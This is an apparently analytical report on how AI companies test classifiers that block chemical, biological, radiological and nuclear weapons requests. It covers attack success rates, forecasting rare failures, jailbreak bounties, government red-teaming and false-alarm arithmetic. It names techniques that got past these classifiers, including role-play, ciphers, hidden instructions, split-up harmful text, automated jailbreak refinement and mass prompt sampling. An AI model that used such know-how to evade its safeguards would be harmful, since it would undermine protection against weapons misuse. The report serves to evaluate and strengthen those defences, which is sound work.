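For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the generated attacks with about 7,000 exchanges from human testers who had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They included only testers whose work was never in the training data. To hold every classifier to the same false-alarm limit, they set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

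About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a linear probe that read all of the main model's layers, a lower rate than against the smallest external classifier. The probe did worse when it read only every second layer, and worse still when it read only every fourth.

Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens and giving extra weight to high-scoring tokens both improved the probe. Together they beat training on the cumulative maximum, the 2025 method for output classifiers, even when the team introduced that method gradually. The team tried averaging windows from 1 to 64 tokens, and about 16 worked best. Unlike the 2025 classifiers, the probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the data, possibly because it has far fewer parameters than a language model.

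Small differences between these scores may be due to chance. If the 1.4% covers all 7,000 exchanges, it represents about 98 successful attacks, and the true rate could be between about 1.1% and 1.7% from random variation alone. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because attempts by the same tester tend to be similar.

The probe's 1.4% failure rate may also be too low, because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the harmful part had already appeared. The 2025 team had investigated this problem and found that late cut-offs accounted for 1.17% of all attempts in its test. A similar share here would nearly double the probe's failure rate.

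The team also tried using the probe to select exchanges for the external Haiku 4.5 classifier to check. On the stored attacks, this could beat the external classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute. The more cautious production version sends 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, which takes about an eighteenth of the compute needed to check everything.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although all of them had the same 0.1% false-alarm limit on WildChat. The paper gives no figure for the difference. As in the 2025 chemistry problem, classifiers with identical false-alarm rates on general conversation can flag scientists' harmless questions at quite different rates. A developer could address this by adding a false-alarm limit for scientific questions when choosing thresholds, as Sharma and colleagues added one for OR-Bench.

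### OpenAI's reported accuracy

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that the reasoning monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models had blocked 98.7% of risky biology prompts in a test, according to Nerds Chalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations to help train the system. OpenAI reported 96% recall for the topic classifier in the two-tier system that followed.

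These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's or with each other. The 98.7% is a share of risky prompts, while the 96% is a share of all biology conversations, most of them presumably harmless. OpenAI deliberately used hard cases in its later test of the monitor, so a lower score there wouldn't mean the monitor had got worse.

Recall should also be reported with a false-positive rate or a precision figure, because a monitor that blocked every biology prompt would have a recall of 100%. Anthropic fixes the false-positive rate before counting the attacks detected, which makes its tests easier to interpret in this respect.

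OpenAI reports testing GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. It ran them on the main model without the production classifiers, so Astra's high refusal rates are evidence about the model's training, not about how well the classifiers work.

The same system card describes a tougher test in which an automated attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists nearly all single attempts can therefore still fail often against a persistent attacker. If it resisted each attempt independently with probability 0.99, it would pass about 90% of the time when the attacker had 10 attempts, but only about 37% of the time when the attacker had 100.

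Persistence can also make an attacker easier to catch. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, reports OpenAI's finding that a successful weapons project would probably need repeated questions over weeks or months. A monitor that misses a few of these messages could still catch the sender through the others.

How reassuring high recall is depends on why the monitor misses some requests. Suppose someone sends 100 harmful requests to a monitor with 98.7% recall. If each request independently has a 1.3% chance of getting through, the monitor will flag nearly all of them and the account will stand out. But if 1.3% of disguises get through every time, a person who has found one of them can send all 100 requests without being flagged. Recall on a stored set would be the same in both cases.

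### Old attacks and generous graders

Stored attacks aren't adapted to new defences. After the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues replayed some of its prompts against improved classifiers, and even fewer succeeded. But the participants had written those prompts for the old classifiers and had no chance to look for weaknesses in the new ones, so the team warns that the results may not be fully representative. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with earlier models has the same bias. Its attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse.

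Developers can also unintentionally overfit a classifier to the test. If a team keeps every change that raises the score on one set of attacks, the score will eventually rise faster than the real protection. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this overfitting and say that people need to attack the system regularly.

The graders have weaknesses too. A rubric gives points for each topic an answer mentions, so a rambling answer can collect enough points just by being long. It can also give points for textbook knowledge that would hardly help anyone make a weapon. In the first bounty, the highest-scoring reports relied mainly on long answers and on innocent-sounding versions of the questions. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. These errors make the classifiers look worse than they are, while replaying old attacks makes them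 look better, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Even with a perfect grader and realistic attacks, a test can miss a failure rate that is low but still matters when there are many attacks. If a classifier stops all 1,000 stored attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a million similar attacks would produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

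*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such failures before they happen. A model gives varying answers to the same prompt, so a jailbreak that fails once might work on the thousandth try. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Two prompts that both failed in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and the first is much more worrying.

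Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it roughly follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*s*)

where *C* and *s* are constants that depend on the model and the kind of prompt. To estimate them, the team takes the ten prompts with the highest probabilities in the test. It plots −ln(−ln *p*) for each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fits a straight line, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts.

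If the probability is written as 10 to the power of −*k*, *k* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The factor is 0.75 in the invented example below. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and the others are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | *k* | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
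| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would very probably have seen none of them work. The forecast implies that a million prompts would likely include one that works about once in every 18 tries.

The same curve also gives the share of prompts that work routinely, for example more than half the time, and the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. For *n* prompts tried once each, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability that prompt *i* produces a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%. An attacker can therefore succeed by trying many prompts, without finding a reliable jailbreak.

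To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with results from up to 90,000 others. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

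The forecasts were better in a smaller, more realistic test, in which the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted three times out of four whether any prompt would work more than half the time. But the test required at least 100 answers for every prompt, which takes a lot of compute.

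Jones and colleagues forecast only what models would answer, but a developer could probably use the same method to forecast what classifiers would miss, by sampling many answers to each stored attack and counting how often an answer gets past the classifiers. The forecast would still assume that future attacks resemble the stored ones. The team tested only attackers who don't adapt, and its forecasts extrapolated over about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 stored attacks to a billion requests would require extrapolating over six.

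## Bounties and paid attempts to break the classifiers

An attacker who fails can work out why and try something else. Tests on stored attacks can't measure how well a classifier holds up against this, so AI companies also pay people to attack their safeguards. One way is a bug bounty, common in computer security, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. When Anthropic announced its bounty programme in August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

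In a bounty for weapons classifiers, the company gives participants a list of forbidden questions and pays the most for a universal jailbreak. Companies also let a few expert teams, some from governments, test the safeguards with much more access than bounty participants get.

### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards the company hadn't yet released. Anthropic ran the programme with HackerOne, which organises bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them after considering their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Those invited ranged from university professors and professional testers to newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

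The participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic told them how the safeguards were arranged. An answer passed if it scored at least half of an unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, a participant could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' total hours from usage logs, which they calibrated against the hours participants reported in a survey. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", a cautious figure at the low end of that range, although the team warns that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

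None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report contained more than five answers, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for survey responses.

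The questions varied widely in difficulty, with only four reports containing a passing answer to the hardest and more than 30 containing one to the easiest. A bounty's result therefore depends a good deal on which questions the company picks. If an attacker could find the hardest question's answer in a textbook, blocking that question would offer little protection. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need a model to answer.

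The prototype tested in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for Anthropic to deploy it. The bounty is good evidence that classifiers can resist a lot of skilled effort when their developer accepts a huge number of false alarms, but much weaker evidence that classifiers practical enough to deploy can do so.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic next opened a different system to anyone who wanted to attack it, from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

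In all, 13,960 people tried the system. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations.

Four entrants passed all eight levels, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second entrant's method borderline, because the entrant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and change the method substantially for some of the others. The other two got answers to every question but had no single method that worked for all of them. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, adding prizes for those who hadn't qualified for the original ones. The most successful attacks used familiar techniques such as role-play, ciphers and rewording.

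The automated grader for participants' answers was a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that the failures changed the result for 0.26% of submissions. It also regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that each of the four successful entrants needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, they took at least three more hours to get the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. The jailbreaks evidently had to be adapted to new questions, which someone without a grader might have struggled to do.

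The report also found that, over the eight questions, the passing answers scored on average about 69% as much as an unguarded model's. On one question they scored slightly more, 4.8 points against 4.4. Anthropic takes the shortfall as a sign that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but it acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. An attacker who needed the missing details would have kept going, so the 69% is a poor guide to the best answers these methods could have produced.

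The demonstration took about as many hours as the first bounty, but it ended with a universal jailbreak. The newer system was presumably much less strict, and participants could check unlimited attempts with its grader, while the first bounty mostly allowed one retry. The questions also differed, so nobody can tell from the results which difference mattered most.

### The ASL-3 bounty and its successor

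In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic invited people to attack the classifiers it was preparing for its ASL-3 protections. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Participants included people from the first bounty and new applicants. The programme ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing bounty on Opus 4.

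Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the outcome only in general terms. The bounty and other tests revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company found effective fixes for the weaknesses behind them. The deployed classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, so the results of the chemical-weapons demonstration don't directly apply to them. Anthropic also warned that they might be less robust than the classifiers in the demonstration because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

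The programme continues under the March 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants get free access to the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers and try to get answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

### Four systems and their vulnerability rates

The most detailed results come from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared human attacks on the four systems described earlier, from the older pair of classifiers to the production-grade version with a probe. Participants in each test tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five, and as universal if it got passing answers to all eight. Since participants attacked some systems much more than others, the paper's main measure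 is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval for the rate | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0 |
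| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0 |

The intervals are not in the paper. They come from applying the exact formula for a Poisson count, the standard model for rare and independent events, to the paper's figures. For the production-grade system, the upper limit is the expected count λ at which seeing one vulnerability or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025

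The solution is λ ≈ 5.57, and dividing it by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 per million. The lower limit is λ ≈ 0.025, or 0.1 per million, the value at which the chance of seeing at least one is 2.5%.

All four intervals overlap, so the counts alone don't establish the paper's ranking. A direct comparison of the oldest and newest systems is also inconclusive, because if the two were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time. The order of the three newer systems is even less certain. One more vulnerability would have raised the production-grade system's rate to 10.1 per million, making it the highest of the three instead of the lowest.

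There is slightly better evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on the older pair. The newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the older pair had 13 in 695,000. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 4% of the time. But this assumes that the vulnerabilities were independent. A participant who found one good method might well have reported several variations of it, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

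The tests also changed between the second system and the third. Cunningham and colleagues list several differences:

- They replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on.
- They raised the top prize to $35,000, with a bonus for answers that had at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.
- They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions.
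- They gave participants free access to the model, where earlier participants had used credits.

Some of these changes should have made attacks easier to find, especially the practice questions. Others could have lowered the measured rate even if the classifiers hadn't improved. For example, free access encourages people to send more queries, and smaller rewards for partial success give them less reason to report an attack that works on six questions. The systems also guarded different models, although the team doesn't think this had much effect on its comparison of the first two.

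Query counts don't measure effort well. The team estimates that participants spent 1,736 hours on the production-grade system, which is about 114 queries an hour. Much of that traffic presumably came from scripts. A participant who automates thousands of minor variations adds far more to the query count than one who spends a day thinking of a new approach.

Newer systems did not consistently take longer to break. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production-grade system took 30.

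The table's zero for the cascade covers only the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The researchers don't say whether those experts also attacked the production-grade system, whose record of no universal jailbreaks comes from a single campaign.

That campaign found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours. If they turn up at random as people work, this result is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate as high as one every 580 hours or so, which is about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person or three weeks for a team of five. A non-expert acting alone would probably not manage it, but a funded group could.

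### OpenAI's private biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for its biological safeguards. The table gives their main terms.

| Model | Testing period | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
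| GPT-5.6 and later models | Ongoing from July 2026 | Not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get all ten biology and chemistry questions answered, each in a new chat. The first team to get all ten answered with several different prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes but added that the prompt must not set off moderation, so a winning prompt would have evaded OpenAI's detection as well as its blocking. Finding a single prompt is harder than Anthropic's task, which let participants adapt a general method to each question.

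In news coverage of the GPT-5.5 bounty, VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) gives the dates and the prize, and NeuronFeed's *OpenAI offers $25,000 bounty for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 bio safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of questions had dropped to five. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's public programme, described in its *Safety Bug Bounty*, excludes jailbreaks and leaves biological risks to the private programmes.

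OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of any of these bounties. Its announcements don't include the number of participants, the hours they spent or the prizes it paid, and in late October 2026 its page for the standing programme still had only the July invitation. Participants can't disclose the results either, because they sign non-disclosure agreements covering their prompts, the model's answers and any findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the classifiers held up, only that OpenAI thought it worthwhile to continue the bounties and to pay more.

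### Government and third-party testers

More information is public about government tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies published accounts of these tests in September 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Its testers had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of their protections removed, OpenAI's internal biology policy, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep testing.

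UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Its team found universal jailbreaks of the monitoring systems, some by hand and some with automated tools. It also found configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave the product without moderation. Even a perfect classifier would not have stopped this content, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the faults. OpenAI fixed the faults, trained some of its classifiers further and tested the monitors against the new jailbreaks.

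OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. By the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off a large number of moderation flags along the way. In normal use, those flags would probably have led to a ban before the attack was finished. Someone with many accounts might last longer, though, and the testers' own success shows that blocking alone wasn't enough. (CAISI's attacks on ChatGPT agent, which the same post describes, concerned computer security and not biology.)

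US CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses they found, including vulnerability to hidden instructions, ciphers and harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, which made it easier to improve an attack step by step. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

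One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. The post doesn't name the new design, but it may have been the exchange classifier, which Anthropic built to deal with scattered requests and disguised answers. If so, the number of jailbreaks the testers found understates their contribution to the classifiers' development.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours. A rise from 10 minutes to just under 7 hours, for example, would match both descriptions.

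The improvement seems to come from targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers, rather than from models simply getting better, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker's team needed about five hours to break one model's protections against biological misuse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute reached a similar conclusion, that differences in robustness usually result from how much effort a company has put into its defences.

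Several hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours that participants in Anthropic's bounties needed to find a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the systems were different, but it suggests that bounty times are a poor guide to what the best-equipped attackers can do, since government specialists often have inside information and tools that bounty participants lack.

FAR.AI has tested classifiers itself. Cunningham and colleagues thank it, along with UK AISI and CAISI, for attacking various versions of Anthropic's system, but don't attribute any finding to a particular tester. It is therefore unclear whether the experts who broke the cascade came from one of these organisations.

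### How bounty participants differ from real attackers

A total such as "over 3,000 hours" adds up many shorter attempts. In Anthropic's first bounty, 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 hours each. In the public demonstration, the average was about 11 hours per person who passed the first level, while the four who passed every level needed at least 33. Most participants therefore stopped after far fewer hours than anyone needed to succeed. A small group working for months would be a different test, even if its total hours were the same.

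Companies also choose who takes part, which affects what the results mean. Anthropic considered applicants' ethical judgement, and OpenAI invites people it already trusts. Bounty participants are probably far better at jailbreaking than a lone non-expert who wants to make a weapon, so a classifier that resists them should also resist most such non-experts. The results are weaker evidence that it would resist a well-funded organisation with its own specialists.

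A bounty is harder to defend against than real misuse would be, because the rules give participants several advantages that a criminal wouldn't have. Participants get feedback on their answers, learn how the safeguards work, and can set off the classifiers thousands of times without losing access. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, whereas in normal operation it could retrain them within days.

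However, an attacker doesn't have to find a jailbreak personally, because one skilled person who publishes or sells a method could help many unskilled ones. In its safeguards report, Anthropic considers the most important threat to be a highly effective universal jailbreak that becomes public and that other people use. The company pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for such methods, and a bounty gives the person who finds one a reason to report it instead of publishing or selling it. A bounty in which participants find a jailbreak is therefore partly successful, provided that the company fixes the weakness.

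It is harder to judge whether the prizes are large enough. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a skilled person who found a high-quality universal jailbreak in 50 hours and earned the top prize of $26,000 would make $520 an hour. But averaged over the time of all participants, including those who failed, the first bounty paid about $20 an hour and the demonstration about $15. In the test of the production-grade system, a full $35,000 prize for the only high-risk vulnerability would also have averaged about $20 an hour, and that attack wasn't universal.

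As classifiers improve, the expected pay for breaking them falls unless the prizes rise. The most skilled people may then choose other work, so a decline in reported jailbreaks could partly reflect weaker attackers. Dividing by the number of queries doesn't correct for this, because a query from an expert counts the same as one from a beginner. OpenAI's decision to double its prize makes sense for this reason, though $50,000 is still modest for months of work with no guarantee of payment.

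Confidentiality limits what anyone outside the companies can check. Anthropic's current rules forbid participants from disclosing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, and the company decides at its discretion which reports earn money. Publishing the methods and questions would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of participants, their hours, or how many questions they got the model to answer. Anthropic has published such figures for several of its tests without revealing a working attack, and OpenAI could do the same.

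## False alarms in ordinary traffic and the arithmetic of rare misuse

Bounties measure how hard it is to get past a classifier, but most people who set one off aren't trying to get past it. They care how often it blocks harmless requests. Anthropic has published several refusal rates from real traffic, and the latest is far lower than the first. But weapons requests are presumably so rare that nearly every alarm can be false even when the false-positive rate is very low. Scientists probably get many more of these false alarms than other users.

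### Refusal rates on real traffic

The table lists Anthropic's main published rates, from the oldest system to the newest.

| Classifiers | Weapons covered | Published rate | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype in the first bounty | CBRN | About 44% refused | Claude.ai |
| Improved version, same constitution | CBRN | About 1.74% false positives | Claude.ai |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers | Chemical | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
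| Production-grade system with a probe | CBRN | 0.05% flagged | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scored without blocking |

Sharma and colleagues cut the false alarm rate by a factor of 25 between their first system, a prototype, and their second, partly by resetting the thresholds and training on more varied data. The second system also did better against the earlier bounty attacks, although participants had written those attacks for the prototype.

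In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users, the chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, not counting requests the model would have refused without them. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.59 points because of chance alone.

The 0.05% in the last row is one query in 2,000. The system only scored this traffic and didn't block it, so the figure doesn't include the extra flags people might cause by rewording and resending blocked requests.

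### Why the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is not like for like

In its summary of the 2026 research, Anthropic compares the last two rows and reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, and the paper makes the same comparison. But the two figures come from measurements that differ in almost everything that affects a refusal rate.

The older figure is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the newer systems cover all four CBRN categories. A wider constitution should catch more harmless text, so this difference makes the newer systems look worse than they are. The older figure is also per conversation and the newer one per query, which probably has the opposite effect, because a conversation with ten queries has ten chances to set off a classifier. The samples also came from different models at different times.

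The choice of thresholds may matter most. Under the 2025 limit, the classifiers could add up to 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer WildChat conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for the earlier systems in their comparison so that those systems would refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. Part of the drop therefore comes from a stricter limit rather than a better classifier.

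Cunningham and colleagues also give a fairer comparison. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the newest system's 0.05% is a drop of about a third. The two systems in between, the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade, refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the newest system. The newest system needs less computation than they do and may resist attacks better. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems guarded different models. According to one caption, the rates come from each system's first week in production, but the main text describes a month of scoring for the newest.

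Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", and a chart in the paper labels it a false-positive rate. The paper's text defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. That share is nearly equal to the false-positive rate only if almost none of the flagged queries were harmful, so treating 0.05% as a false-positive rate assumes that the classifier's precision is very low.

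### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 10 million conversations include 10 in which someone really is seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon. Both numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose also that the classifier has 95% recall, as in Anthropic's test on stored chemical-weapons attacks, and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Then

true flags = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false flags = 0.0005 × 9,999,990 ≈ 5,000

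precision = 9.5 / (9.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.19%

The classifier catches 9 or 10 of the 10 real cases, but it raises more than 500 false alarms for each one it catches. Catching all 10 would hardly change this ratio, because the 5,000 false alarms would remain and precision would still be only 0.2%.

For half of the alarms to be real, the number of false alarms would have to fall to 9.5. That is a false-positive rate of about one in a million, roughly 500 times lower than 0.05%.

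A developer would find it very hard to show in advance that a classifier was that accurate. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genome-writing plans, reports that the system refused none of 288 legitimate plans. At 95% confidence, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 1.03%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million harmless conversations with no false alarms, and someone would have to confirm that the conversations were harmless.

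The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If the classifier flags a known share of all traffic, then

precision = recall × share of conversations that are harmful / flag rate

The table applies this to 10 million conversations with a flag rate of 0.05% and a recall of 95%. The harmful shares are assumptions.

| Harmful conversations (assumed) | Flags in total | Real | False | Precision |
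|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one in a million) | 5,000 | 9.5 | 4,990.5 | 0.19% |
| 100 (one in 100,000) | 5,000 | 95 | 4,905 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 (one in 10,000) | 5,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 19% |

The flag rate is the same in every row, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth. There is some reason to expect the share of misuse to be low. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that the vast amount of AI use in biology is legitimate, but that statement isn't precise enough to use in the formula. Even in the last row, where misuse is 100 times as common as in the first, four out of five alarms are false.

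### Where the false alarms fall

An overall rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users. People who use a chatbot to write emails or plan holidays rarely mention pathogens, so their conversations should almost never set off a weapons classifier.

Suppose that biology makes up 2% of traffic and receives every flag. (Both are assumptions.) The flag rate among biology requests is then

0.05% / 2% = 2.5%

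or one request in 40. If the flags all fell on a narrower group of subjects, such as virology and toxicology, that made up 0.2% of traffic, the rate there would be 25%.

These examples somewhat exaggerate how concentrated the flags are, because other text, such as ciphers, is also flagged. But the published tests also suggest that flags are concentrated. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% of WildChat chemistry conversations, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added on general Claude.ai traffic. The ratio is only a rough guide because the samples came from different services.

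A rate of 2.5% per request also understates the effect on researchers who use AI agents. An agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one analysis, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* points out that a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2.5% chance of a flag, about 40% of tasks would be flagged at least once. In practice, the steps of a project resemble one another, so flags would probably cluster in a few projects that fail repeatedly, while many others finish without trouble.

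### What low precision means for different responses

Whether a precision of 0.2% is acceptable depends on what the company does after a flag. If a flag blocks one answer, the classifier in the example above denies 5,000 people an answer and interrupts 9 or 10 attempts to get help with a weapon. Many people would accept that tradeoff, given how much harm a biological attack could do. They might not accept it if the same few hundred virologists were denied all 5,000 answers.

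Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. On Anthropic's Fable line, a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. OpenAI has changed how it trains its main models for a similar reason, and trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. The GPT-5 system card argues that yes-or-no refusals suit biology badly, because a model can often answer a question safely in general terms even when a detailed answer would be dangerous. This training doesn't change what a separate classifier does, but it may leave the classifier with fewer dangerous answers to stop.

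Human review takes much more time. If a reviewer needed 10 minutes per flag (an assumption), 5,010 flags would take about 835 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless conversations. People who read hundreds of false alarms in a row may also start to miss the real ones. A company can run another automated check on the flags before reviewers see them. If that check cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, reviewers would get about 50 false flags and 9 true ones, a precision of about 15%, and could read them all in a day or two.

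Banning users after a single flag would be indefensible at this precision, since more than 99% of those banned would be innocent. Companies can instead wait for several flags on the same account. Suppose a user has 200 conversations in a month and the company reviews any account with at least three flags. If each conversation has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the user has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being reviewed. Under the same rule, a biologist whose conversations each have a 2.5% chance of a false flag has about an 88% chance of being reviewed.

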